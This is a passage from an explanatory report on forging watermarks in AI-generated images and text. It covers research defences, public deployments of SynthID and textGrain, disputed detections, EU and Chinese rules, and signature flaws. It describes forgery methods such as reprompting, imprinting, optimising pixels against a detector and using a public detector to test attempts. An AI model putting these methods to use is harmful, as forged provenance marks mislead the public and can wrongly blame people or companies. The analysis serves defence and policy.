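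The measured errors are consistent with this. For Tree-Ring images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average squared error was 0.25 when the provider recovered the noise from a genuine image, 0.62 when a forger used the same model, and 1.29 when the forger used Stable Diffusion 3. Unrelated noise would give an error of 2. A watermark can survive errors this large, so the forgery may still pass the ordinary detector, but the provider can use the error to recognise it.

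The study measures the error in two ways. One compares the overall direction of the recovered noise with that of the original. The other divides the noise into small patches, compares how the values in each patch vary together, and averages the results for the five worst patches. Both need the original marked noise.

The researchers report their results as AUC, the probability that the test rates a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine image. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the forger and the provider used different models, the overall comparison usually scored above 0.99. When both used Stable Diffusion 2.1, it scored between 0.96 and 0.98 for reprompted images, and when both used Stable Diffusion 3, between 0.92 and 0.98. The researchers argue that a forger will rarely have the provider's exact model, which is plausible only if the provider keeps its model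 private.

A test with a high AUC can also perform poorly at a strict threshold. If the scores of genuine and forged images follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.955 would catch only about 53% of forgeries when its threshold is set to flag 1% of genuine images. At a threshold that flags 0.1%, it would catch about 24%.

Wang and colleagues retested both measures with other watermarks and a forger who had the provider's model. The overall comparison flagged only 20% to 24% of reprompted forgeries, but 97% to 98% of blurred genuine images. The patch comparison raised false alarms on at most 3.6% of images and caught at most 21% of these forgeries.

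The original study tested 14 kinds of image distortion and found that the recovered noise stayed similar under most of them. The two papers used different watermarks, so their results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a provider can't rely on this test when the forger has the same model, because ordinary editing can damage the noise as much as copying does. The original study's main experiments also used standard forgery attacks that didn't try to avoid the test.

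### Recording what the picture should show

When *SemBind* rejects a forgery, the detector gives the same result as for an unmarked image, so the provider never learns that somebody tried to forge its watermark or whose image they copied. Wang and colleagues argue that a detector should report such attempts, which would let the provider investigate, change keys or warn platforms.

Their design, Tripwire-WM, uses a part of the starting noise that some watermarks leave empty. Each number in the noise has a sign and a magnitude. Two undetectable schemes, one based on pseudorandom codes and the other called Gaussian Shading++, put the watermark only in the signs. Tripwire-WM leaves the signs alone and uses the magnitudes to record what the picture shows:

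1. The software writes a serial number for the image into the signs and uses the key to generate a matching set of magnitudes.
2. It generates a draft picture from this noise and the user's prompt.
3. A secret neural network turns the draft's content into a short string of bits. The software adds error correction and scrambles the result with the key.
4. Each scrambled bit determines whether a magnitude stays the same or changes to its mirror image in the distribution. For example, a value at the 30th percentile would become one at the 70th.
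5. The software generates the final picture from the same signs and the new magnitudes.

The draft is needed because the noise has to describe a picture that doesn't exist yet. Mirroring magnitudes leaves their overall distribution unchanged, and Wang and colleagues prove that the watermark remains undetectable to anyone without the key.

To check a picture, the detector reads the serial number from the signs, regenerates the original magnitudes and works out which ones changed. It then compares the recorded content with what the picture shows. A forger who copies the noise also copies the record, which still describes the source image. The detector can therefore report the picture as forged and use the serial number to identify the source. If heavy editing has made the record unreadable, the detector reports the picture as unverified without raising an alert.

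On MS-COCO, when the forger had the provider's own model, Tripwire-WM accepted no imprints and reported them all as forged. It accepted at most 1.8% of reprompted images. At a false positive rate of one in a million, it accepted at least 99% of genuine images. Wang and colleagues report that it was as robust to processing as the watermarks it builds on.

Their threat model assumes the forger has the complete design and possibly the weights of the image generator, but doesn't have the key or the content-reading network and can't query the detector. This is a more demanding assumption than the one in *CSGuard*, but there is no mathematical guarantee that the network stays secret. A forger who obtained it could search for a picture that looked different to people but matched the recorded content. The provider also has to generate every image twice.

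### Proving that the mark was there from the start

Tripwire-WM needs a private detector. Ko and Kim's PP-Mark lets anyone check an image using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it.

The provider combines a secret key with a hash of the prompt, model, random seed and image size to produce a public value, which determines the watermark's pattern at 1,000 positions in the starting noise. The provider then issues a proof that this value came from the secret key and that the recorded noise follows the pattern. The proof also includes a hash of the finished image's pixels, so nobody can attach the proof to another image.

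PP-Mark can check an image in two modes. Score mode measures only how well the recovered noise fits the pattern, while accept mode also requires a valid proof for that exact image. According to Ko and Kim's theorem, a forger without the key could pass accept mode only by breaking the hash function or the proof system, or by getting past a spot check.

The spot check covers 32 of the 1,000 positions, chosen by a hash that depends on the image. It detects a mismatch 98.7% of the time if 125 positions don't follow the pattern, but only about 28% of the time if 10 don't. These figures assume that the image and the recorded noise were fixed before anyone learned which positions the check would cover.

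Ko and Kim tested both modes with an attacker who had full access to the detector and could make tiny changes to every pixel. In score mode, the attack succeeded on 76% of images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 11% with the larger SDXL. The same attack succeeded every time against six other watermarks on Stable Diffusion 2.1. In accept mode, it never succeeded, because any changed pixel invalidates the proof.

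They also tried imprinting watermarks copied from Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading images. PP-Mark's score mode accepted at most 2% of these, but this is weak evidence of security because the test didn't try copying PP-Mark's own watermark. Like those two schemes, PP-Mark puts its pattern in the starting noise, so score mode may well be open to that attack.

Score mode survives ordinary edits fairly well. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it detected 94% of images after strong JPEG compression, 87% after cropping to three-quarters of the area and 85% after a 75-degree rotation. Accept mode fails after any of these edits. Its proof takes an estimated 17 seconds to create and occupies 2.8 megabytes. If a website removes the proof, the image becomes unverified again.

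An ordinary digital signature on the image would also fail if any pixel changed. Ko and Kim acknowledge that a signature is simpler and is enough if people trust the signer. Their proof adds evidence that the provider embedded the watermark. In their tests, an authorised signer could validly sign all 100 unmarked images, but none of them passed PP-Mark's verification.

### Comparing the results

The table gives each design's results alongside what the forger knew. The percentages aren't a ranking, because the attacks and thresholds differ.

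| Design | Attack | Forgeries accepted | What the forger knew | Genuine content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four random keys, text | Counting or training on samples | 1–26% | The scheme, but not the keys | 97% accepted |
| Four random keys, text | Sorting samples by key first | Up to 62%, or 65% with labelled samples | The scheme, in the most successful SelfHash attacks | 97% accepted |
| Four random keys, Tree-Ring | Averaging 200 or more images | 2% | Only marked images | 99% accepted |
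| *CSGuard* | Reprompting | 28% | Neither the model nor the scheme | 100% detected |
| Overall noise comparison, retested | Reprompting | 76–80% not flagged | The provider's model | 97–98% of blurred images wrongly flagged |
| Tripwire-WM | Reprompting and imprinting | 0–1.8% | The provider's model | At least 99% accepted |
| PP-Mark, score mode | Optimising pixels against the detector | 11–76% | Full access to the detector | 74–100% detected after edits |
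| PP-Mark, accept mode | Optimising pixels against the detector | 0% | Full access to the detector | Rejected after any pixel change |

Designs that tolerate ordinary edits can still be vulnerable to small malicious ones. Aremu and colleagues don't try to stop someone from reversing the meaning of a genuine answer. Tripwire-WM's record describes a picture's general content and has to survive normal processing, so it may still match after a forger changes a small but damaging detail, such as the wording on a sign. PP-Mark's accept mode would reject that picture, but it would also reject a genuine one that a website had compressed.

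## What has happened with watermarks in public use

Most of the forgers described so far were researchers attacking watermarks on their own computers. In public use, a company chooses the key and the threshold, people see only a short label, and a wrong label can discredit a real photograph or its owner. This began to matter much more in 2026, when several companies extended watermarks to new products and Google let anyone check a file.

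### Which products carry which watermark

Google says that more than 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). An earlier Google post, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, gave a total of just over 20 billion.

Some of the content carrying Google's SynthID watermark comes from other companies. In 2025, Google announced in *SynthID Detector* that the chip maker Nvidia would use the watermark on videos from its Cosmos models. A May 2026 article, *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*, also lists OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs among the companies adopting it. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Apple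 will follow "soon".

| Company | Watermarked content | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video and audio | SynthID |
| Google | Text from the Gemini app and website | SynthID-Text |
| OpenAI | Images (since May 2026) and audio (since July 2026) | SynthID |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU (rollout announced October 2026) | textGrain |
| Anthropic | Text from Claude, worldwide | A version of SynthID-Text |
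| Nvidia | Video from Cosmos models | SynthID |
| Kakao | AI-generated content | SynthID |

OpenAI also attaches signed metadata to its images, stating their origin under an industry standard called C2PA. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that this metadata can hold more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot or an upload can destroy it. A forger who has learned to imitate SynthID still can't produce OpenAI's signature, so an image with both signals is better evidence of origin than one with only the watermark. However, a missing signature doesn't indicate forgery, because genuine images often lose theirs.

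The text watermarks are newer and exist mainly because of the EU AI Act. Information Age reports that the Act's rules on making AI text detectable took effect on August 2, 2026, with an exception for very short text. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promised that models launched in the EU on or after that date would carry a watermark from their first day. Search Engine Journal reports that the company at first named no model that already carried one.

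### OpenAI's text watermark

OpenAI announced textGrain on October 5, 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Like the other text watermarks, it works through the model's choice of words and adds no special characters. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source and add details to its technical report. OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for that comparison when it announced the watermark.

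At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI says the rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less freedom in choosing words.

A 1% false positive rate is too high for serious accusations, but a stricter threshold would miss much more marked text. If the scores for marked and unmarked text follow bell curves of the same width, the published figures imply that marked text has an average z-score of about 3.2 at 200 tokens and 4.0 at 400. The table shows the effect of stricter thresholds under this assumption.

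| False positive rate | Detected at 200 tokens | Detected at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (OpenAI's figures) | 80% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 (estimate) | 53% | 81% |
| 1 in a million (estimate) | 6% | 22% |

The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common marked text is. ChatGPT's text carries the watermark only in the EU, and business customers elsewhere have to switch it on. Suppose 1% of the 200-token passages checked are marked. Among 10,000 passages, the detector would correctly flag 80 of the 100 marked ones and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 others. More than half of the positive results would be wrong, even if nobody had forged a watermark.

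Detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words were changed, according to Rijo's headline. A watermark whose pattern depends on several preceding tokens would behave roughly like this. If the pattern depended on three, for example, replacing a quarter of the tokens at random would leave only about 32% of the tokens unchanged and with their original context. Such watermarks are also the hardest to forge by counting words. But one result about editing isn't enough to establish how textGrain works, and the laboratory results on SynthID-Text may not apply to it.

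The API version also complicates attribution, because other businesses build it into their own products. Customers in any country can turn the watermark on for selected models, and OpenAI is working with cloud companies to offer it through their services. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, so a genuine textGrain result could come from a shop's customer service assistant or a writing app that never mentions OpenAI.

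### Who can run the detectors

In 2025, journalists, media professionals and researchers had to join a waiting list to use Google's detection website. Google later added checks to its Gemini chatbot, and in May 2026 it previewed a detection service for software developers. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) lists Shutterstock, Snap and Canva among the companies given early access. Google opened the website to everyone on October 7 (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026).

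OpenAI also has a public tool that checks images, audio and PDFs for both SynthID and signed metadata. Developers can run the same check automatically, and organisations can apply for higher usage limits.

For text, however, OpenAI limits the textGrain detector to researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". In December, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether the companies' tools had written a text. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

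A public detector helps a forger even if it returns only yes or no, because the forger can test each attempt and publish one that passes. If an attack works 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, a forger who makes 22 of them has about a 90% chance of at least one success. Without a detector, the forger couldn't tell which attempts had worked, so any one fake they published would probably fail.

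A detector that gives exact scores would help a forger much more than one that answers only yes or no, as Milis and colleagues found for text. Limiting the number of checks and noticing when someone submits hundreds of slightly different versions of one file can therefore matter as much as keeping the detector private.

Public access also makes forging a watermark more useful. When only a few specialists could check for one, a forger could have fooled only them. Now a forger can rely on strangers to upload a picture to Google's tool and share the result.

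Keeping a detector private has a drawback too, because someone wrongly accused on the basis of a textGrain result can't repeat the test without help from OpenAI or an approved organisation. Public tools let outsiders find mistakes, and outsiders have already found several.

### When several companies use SynthID

For text, SynthID is a method anyone can use. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) announced its release in a widely used software library, so a developer can add the watermark to another model with their own key. Google's detector for Gemini text shouldn't flag that developer's text, or Claude's, as long as the keys differ.

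Giving each company its own watermark key makes it possible to tell their text apart, but it makes checking harder. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model, such as DeepSeek, and each mark its output with a different key. A reader who finds a suspicious text would have to try a hundred detectors. If each had a false positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, at least one would flag an unmarked text 63% of the time. A correct match would identify the company that ran the model, but that company didn't develop it and might also run other models.

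Google's partners use SynthID for images under agreements with Google. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says the public detector can check whether a file came from Google or its partners, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. The detector's website refers to "a SynthID partner". Such a result would show that the file may have come from one of these companies, but not which one. OpenAI's tool is more specific, since it looks for a SynthID watermark "originating from OpenAI".

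The tools must therefore have some way of distinguishing the companies' watermarks. In *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page written before the public launch, Google said Gemini could recognise only content made by Google's own AI, although other companies had started using SynthID. Each company might have its own key, or the companies might share a pattern whose payload identifies the company. The payload in the partners' version is more than large enough to distinguish a handful of companies, but the tools' behaviour fits both explanations.

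Someone who learned to imitate Nvidia's watermark would know little about OpenAI's if the companies use separate keys. But if they share a pattern, someone who could already forge one company's watermark might only need to change the payload to blame another. Batorski and colleagues' attack on text watermarks did something similar to user names. Sharing the technology also lets more organisations have pictures watermarked, so there are more places where access could leak or an employee could misuse it.

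A hoax from July 2026 shows how easily people can confuse the technology's name with the company's. A picture that appeared to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed circulated widely on social media. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found "a Google SynthID watermark" in it.

That phrase doesn't show whose model made the picture, because OpenAI had been adding SynthID to its images since May. Knowing which detector was used could narrow it down, since at the time a positive result from Gemini should have meant Google's own AI, and one from OpenAI's tool should have meant OpenAI's. Blaming a company for allowing the picture would require knowing whose model made it, but exposing the hoax didn't, since any of these companies' watermarks would have been evidence that AI was involved.

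### Genuine watermarks on real photographs

A watermark can also end up on a real photograph without any error or forgery. According to MSPowerUser's *Google Photos' SynthID AI labels on AI content*, Google adds SynthID when someone changes a picture with the generative features of Magic Editor in Google Photos, although some edits may be too small for the watermark to register. If a photographer used these features to remove a passer-by, Google's detector could correctly find a watermark in a picture of a real event.

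The wording of a detector's result matters. Google usually says that its AI generated *or edited* a file, but in the example shown by GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026), the public detector's label reads "This media was made with Google AI". If that label appeared on a real photograph with one retouched corner, most readers would think the whole scene was invented.

Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph might not need to forge a watermark, because editing the picture with a company's AI can add a genuine one. This isn't forgery as defined here, since the company's system did produce the edited file. But it creates the same false impression as a forged watermark, and making the watermark more secure wouldn't prevent it. The best defence is an earlier copy of the photograph without the watermark, preferably the original camera file.

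Fact-checkers don't have to rely on the watermark alone. *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march*, by the British charity Full Fact, reports that a picture said to show a march on May 16 contained a SynthID watermark. Full Fact also found that people had been sharing the picture since at least February. The earlier date disproves the claim about the march even if the watermark came from a minor edit or the detector made a mistake.

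### Disputed results

If a detector flags a photograph that its owner insists is real, there are several possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Is the watermark in the file? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector made an error | No | The provider examines the file and finds no watermark |
| A chatbot misreported the detector's result | Not necessarily | A new chat or a separate tool gives a different answer |
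| Somebody edited the photograph with AI | Yes | An earlier copy without the watermark, and a record of the edit |
| Somebody forged the watermark | Yes | An earlier copy without the watermark, and no record of the provider's AI processing the file |

In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a picture of a crying person that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first answered that the picture contained markers showing that someone had manipulated it with Google's AI. In the third test, it said that Google's AI had not made the picture. Both answers could be true, since Google's AI could have edited a picture it didn't make. But The Intercept took the later answer as a reversal, as most users would, and questioned SynthID's reliability.

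A forged watermark is unlikely to explain why Gemini's answer about the same file changed, because a detector that runs the same calculation each time should return the same score. The inconsistency more likely comes from something around the detector, such as how Gemini calls it or words its result. The answer could also change if the picture was resized or compressed differently between tests and its score was close to the threshold.

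Six months later, the fact-checking site Lead Stories found this kind of fault in Gemini. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) reports that its staff noticed Gemini giving contradictory answers about one video in different chats. They took a photo and a video with a camera and made another of each with Gemini. They then uploaded one real and one AI-generated file to each of four chats, in different orders, and asked Gemini whether each file had a SynthID watermark.

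When asked about a second file, Gemini repeated its answer about the first every time. It reported a watermark in a real file that followed an AI-generated one, and missed the watermark in an AI-generated file that followed a real one. The fault also occurred across formats, so asking about an unmarked photograph first could make Gemini miss the watermark in a video. Several staff members reproduced the fault with other files.

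After each question, Gemini displayed a message that it was contacting a detection tool, so Schenk suspected that the chatbot was mixing up the results. On July 16, Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this. The fault could also explain the conflicting answers The Intercept received if another file came first in one of those chats, but there is no direct evidence that one did, or that the fault already existed in January.

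This was more damaging than an ordinary false positive because the error rate depended on upload order, and it was 100% for a real photograph that followed a marked one. Even a watermark with a perfect detector and a mathematical proof against forgery would have produced the same wrong answers.

The third dispute may involve the detector. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

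Chance alone is an unlikely explanation if the detector's false positive rate is very low. Suppose someone checked 5,000 genuine photographs with a detector that wrongly flags one in a million. The expected number of errors would be 0.005, and the chance of five would be less than one in a trillion. The rate would have to be about one in 1,000 for five errors to be expected. But a shared feature of the pictures, such as how a phone or website processes them, could trigger errors far more often than a test on random photographs would suggest.

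AI editing could also explain some of the results. A politician who posts a picture may not know that a photographer or assistant used an AI tool on it, and many people wouldn't think of removing a shadow as using AI. The owners' denials are therefore stronger evidence that AI didn't make the pictures than that AI didn't edit them.

The update makes a fault in the tool more likely, since Google had little reason to change a detector that was working correctly. But an update can also change the threshold or the wording of the results, so it doesn't prove on its own that all five pictures were unmarked. Nothing in Full Fact's findings suggests forgery. A forger would have had to get watermarked versions of the five pictures to the politicians before they posted them, or trick the people checking into using altered copies.

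### Claims of forgery in public use

In April 2026, The Verge reported a claim that someone had reverse-engineered SynthID and could insert its watermark into other content. Google denied the claim. The following month, an article on SynthID's adoption by OpenAI and Nvidia still left open whether anyone had cracked the system.

The claim is plausible in principle. Google's image watermark, SynthID, is post-hoc, and researchers have copied several watermarks of that type, each from a single picture. SynthID may be harder to forge, because Gowal and colleagues designed it with forgery in mind and the schemes differ greatly in how easily their patterns can be moved between pictures. A convincing demonstration would have to show that Google's detector accepts a large share of altered pictures, that it rejects the same pictures without the alteration, and that the method works on pictures other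 than those used to develop it. A few successful examples wouldn't be enough, because they could be the best of many attempts.

Because of the fault in Gemini, someone who checked a genuine SynthID picture and then a supposed forgery in the same chat could have received a positive result for both, even if the forgery contained no watermark. Any demonstration that relied on Gemini before the July fix would need a new chat for every file to rule this out. Since October, outsiders have been able to use the separate detection website instead.

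Dong, Shuai and colleagues forged the watermark of Amazon's Titan image generator on a large scale. They did this as a security test, not to deceive anyone about where a picture came from.

None of the incidents described here is a confirmed case of malicious forgery. The Lead Stories case was a chatbot error. The causes of the White House result and Full Fact's five results are less certain, but an error or AI editing would explain them more simply than forgery would. In the McConnell case, the watermark helped to expose a fake picture, and nobody has given a reason to think the watermark was forged.

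This record is weak evidence that malicious forgery is rare, because a successful forgery looks like an ordinary detection. People investigate when the owner of a real photograph objects, as the politicians did. They are much less likely to investigate if a forger puts OpenAI's watermark on an image from another company's model, since the detection would be right that the image is AI-generated and wrong only about the company. A forged text watermark might never be discovered, because so few people can run the detectors.

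## What a detected mark proves about origin

A detector tests only whether a watermark is present. Showing that a company's AI produced a text or picture also requires evidence that the company's own software added the watermark and that its model produced the disputed part. Blaming a person requires further evidence of who used the model.

### What the providers claim

The companies make only limited claims about what their watermarks prove. Anthropic writes that a watermark can show only that Claude was "likely involved with the content at some point", and its help page calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive". Even if Claude wrote a text, somebody may have changed it or added to it since.

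OpenAI also says that finding its watermark doesn't show how much its tools contributed, who wrote or owns the content, who is legally responsible for it, whether it is accurate, or whether the law required anyone to disclose the use of AI.

All these caveats are about what a genuine watermark means, and neither company's help page mentions that someone else might have forged it. OpenAI says a detection is evidence that one of its tools "likely processed the content", but that inference is safe only if forgeries are rare. Gowal and colleagues at Google, however, name forgery as one of an attacker's two main goals, with the aim of blaming someone for "a potentially incriminating piece of content".

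United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that professors, hiring managers and courts don't read Anthropic's help pages before relying on a detection, so they may never see any caveats. It also cites the attack that forged watermarks more than 80% of the time, but that rate is for green-list schemes. The attack rarely worked on SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark.

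### How much a few forgeries matter

Suppose someone checks 10,000 texts, 2,000 of which come from the provider's model. The detector flags 80% of these and 1% of unmarked texts, roughly the rates OpenAI reported for 200-token passages about psychology. In a second scenario, 200 of the other 8,000 texts are forgeries, which the detector flags as often as it flags the model's own texts. All these inputs are assumptions, and the number of forgeries is a pure guess.

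| Source of the texts | Texts, no forgeries | Flagged | Texts, 200 forgeries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's model | 2,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Unmarked texts from elsewhere | 8,000 | 80 | 7,800 | 78 |
| Forgers | 0 | 0 | 200 | 160 |
| Total flagged | | 1,680 | | 1,838 |
| Genuine share of flagged texts | | 95% | | 87% |

Forgeries make up only 2% of the texts in the second scenario, but they cause about twice as many wrong attributions as unmarked texts flagged by chance. A better detector wouldn't solve this. Even if it flagged every marked text, genuine or forged, and no unmarked ones, only 2,000 of the 2,200 flagged texts (91%) would be genuine.

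The average over 10,000 texts is also a poor guide to a disputed one. People rarely argue about who wrote a routine product description. They argue about texts that could embarrass a company or get a student expelled, and those are the texts that somebody has a reason to forge. For a single text, the odds that it is genuine rather than forged are

odds after detection = odds before × (share of genuine texts detected / share of forgeries detected)

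If a forgery and a genuine text were equally likely before the test, and the detector accepts 80% of each, they are still equally likely after a detection. The detection makes it unlikely that the text is ordinary unmarked text, but it doesn't help determine whether the text is genuine or forged.

A detected watermark is much better evidence of origin if the watermark is hard to forge. If a detector accepted 80% of genuine texts and only 4% of forgeries, a detection would raise the odds that a text is genuine from even to 20 to 1, or about 95%. But a forger who can use a detector will publish only the fakes that pass. The detector would then accept every published forgery and still only 80% of genuine texts, so a detection would slightly favour forgery. A separate test for traces of forgery could shift the odds again if the text is long enough.

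### What the EU Code asks of providers

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI content using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. It doesn't require a watermark that nobody can forge. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) details how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

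The Code treats forgery as part of robustness. Signatories have to assess how well their marks resist malicious copying, removal, regeneration and modification. The measure is whether their systems can "verify marking integrity", meaning they can detect tampering with a mark to misrepresent where content came from. This seems to cover an altered payload that names the wrong user, but it's less clear that it covers a forger who learns the pattern and marks new text, since that forger doesn't tamper with an existing mark.

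The Code sets no limit on how often forgeries may succeed. Signatories decide which attacks are plausible threats to their products, and they can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They may ask independent experts to test their marks, but they don't have to. A company could therefore follow the Code and still use a watermark that published attacks can forge, if it judged those attacks implausible.

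The rules on access to detectors create some risk. The public must generally have a free way to check any content it may see. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must get free access with no limit on the number of requests. Unlimited requests would also help a forger, so a stolen newsroom account could be valuable. Elsewhere, the Code encourages limits on the rate of requests and requires security measures where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks.

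A provider can offer its detector as an online service, as downloadable software, or as a public specification. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) that releasing the software or specification would be dangerous for most current watermarks, because the detector contains the key.

The Code lets signatories restrict the plain-text detector to verified experts until the technology improves, because the detector's results may be misleading. Restricting the detector also makes it harder for forgers to check whether it accepts their forged marks.

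A requirement that users be able to download a signed record of a detection result would help in disputes like those over Gemini's contradictory answers. The record would contain a hash of the file, the detector's identity and the time. Unlike a screenshot of a chatbot, it would show what the detector reported about that exact file, though it still wouldn't show who put the watermark there.

### China's ban on forged labels

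Chinese law applies directly to people who forge AI labels. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on September 1, 2025. Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels, or to supply tools or services for doing so. It also forbids harming other people's legitimate rights through improper labelling, which could cover putting an AI label on someone's real photograph. The EU Code applies only to companies that sign it, but it requires them to prohibit users from tampering with metadata.

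The Chinese labels are mainly visible notices and metadata, and the rules only encourage watermarks. The metadata has to include the provider's name or code and a number for the piece of content. Online platforms must look for it and label what they find in one of three ways:

- If the metadata clearly identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI made the content, the label says that it may be AI-generated.
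- If the platform finds only other traces of AI, the label says that it is suspected to be AI-generated.

Metadata therefore leads to the most definite label, even though anyone with the right software can edit unsigned metadata. The measures themselves don't require a signature, although they refer providers to mandatory national standards. The ban may deter some forgers, which would make labels more reliable on average, but it doesn't help anyone recognise a forged label.

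### What a signature adds

C2PA, the industry standard for signed metadata, offers much better protection against forgery than unsigned metadata. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), its basic unit is the manifest, a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The manifest normally includes a hash of the file, so the two no longer match if someone changes the file. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.

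The EU Code encourages providers to record the company, the AI system and the time in this metadata, and allows them to add the model and version. A surviving manifest could therefore distinguish between two models that share a watermark.

But screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove manifests, and plain text can't carry them. So the Code generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio and video, but only a watermark for plain text. Plain text is also the hardest content to watermark reliably, and it has no signature to back up the watermark.

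Even when the manifest survives, its signature shows only that nobody has changed the statements since someone signed them with a particular key. The statements may be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with 500 AI-generated images. The researchers watermarked the images, then attached signed manifests that described ordinary photo editing and left out the AI-origin field, as the standard allows. The signatures were valid, and the watermarks correctly identified the images as AI-generated. The researchers used a certificate they issued themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a public checking tool would have trusted the signer.

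Nemecek and colleagues propose checking both signals and flagging any contradiction between them. Their method classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including copies that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot.

However, every watermark in that test was genuine. If someone forged a watermark on a real photograph that still had an accurate signature from the camera, the two signals would contradict each other in the same way, and the method would classify the photograph as a fake. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but it takes other evidence to tell whether the signature or the watermark is misleading.

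### Nikon's false signatures

A camera has already signed pictures it didn't take. In September 2025, Nikon Z6 III owner Adam Horshack found a flaw in how the camera handled multiple exposures, heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports. The camera could combine a picture from another camera with a blank exposure and sign the result as its own, so Horshack didn't have to break the cryptography.

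Horshack later used the flaw to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon paused its authentication service and confirmed that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But heise online's *Photo news* reports that other verification sites continued to accept the false pictures. Revoking a certificate works only if the person or program checking the signature also looks up whether the certificate is still valid.

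Watermarks are harder still to revoke. If a key leaks, the provider can mark new content with a different key, but its detector has to keep the old one to recognise older content. The EU Code requires this when a provider replaces a detector. Anyone with the leaked key could keep making fakes that the detector accepts and claim they were made before the change.

Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* recommends linking watermarks to manifests, so that a watermark can be used to find a missing manifest. This should also make copied watermarks less useful. A watermark copied from one picture to another would lead to the first picture's manifest, and a person comparing that manifest with the second picture could see that they don't match.

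Microsoft has high confidence in a signature only if the signer worked in a highly secure environment. It says that conventional offline cameras can't meet this standard without a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. An enclave would protect the signing key, but Horshack never needed the key, so the camera also has to check what it is signing.

### Provider logs and privacy

A provider that keeps copies of what its models produce can compare a disputed file with them. For images, Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a watermark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint, a short numerical description that changes little when someone edits the picture. An unrelated photograph with a forged watermark would fail this test because the provider would have no matching fingerprint. A genuine AI image with a small malicious edit could still pass.

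Storing fingerprints costs money, and the number of false matches grows with the collection. Gowal and colleagues therefore expect providers to delete fingerprints after a certain time. A genuine image would then also fail the test. Microsoft doesn't consider fingerprints reliable enough for high-confidence results, but says they can help human investigators.

A full log of text is more useful in a dispute but much more invasive. People ask chatbots about their health, their employers and their marriages, and the answers alone can reveal what they asked. The EU Code makes logs optional and doesn't accept them as a substitute for marks. Companies that keep logs may record only outputs. They must let users control what is logged and for how long, and must delete the records once they are no longer needed for their purpose.

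These protections make logs weaker evidence. If users can turn logging off, a missing entry doesn't prove that a text is forged. If the provider records only outputs, the log also lacks the prompts that would expose a planted entry, such as a teacher's request to paraphrase a student's essay.

China's measures require a provider to keep the related logs only when it leaves out the visible label at a user's request, and then for at least six months. If a text surfaces a year later, there may be no record to compare it with.

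A company that denies its model wrote something harmful also has a conflict of interest, because it holds the log that could settle the matter. An independent examiner would need access to that log, which would reveal private conversations to another party.

### Whether marks still help

Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are more useful for measuring how much AI content a website or school receives than for judging individual texts. They compare this to testing wastewater, which can track a disease in a city without testing each resident. An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can estimate the share of AI texts:

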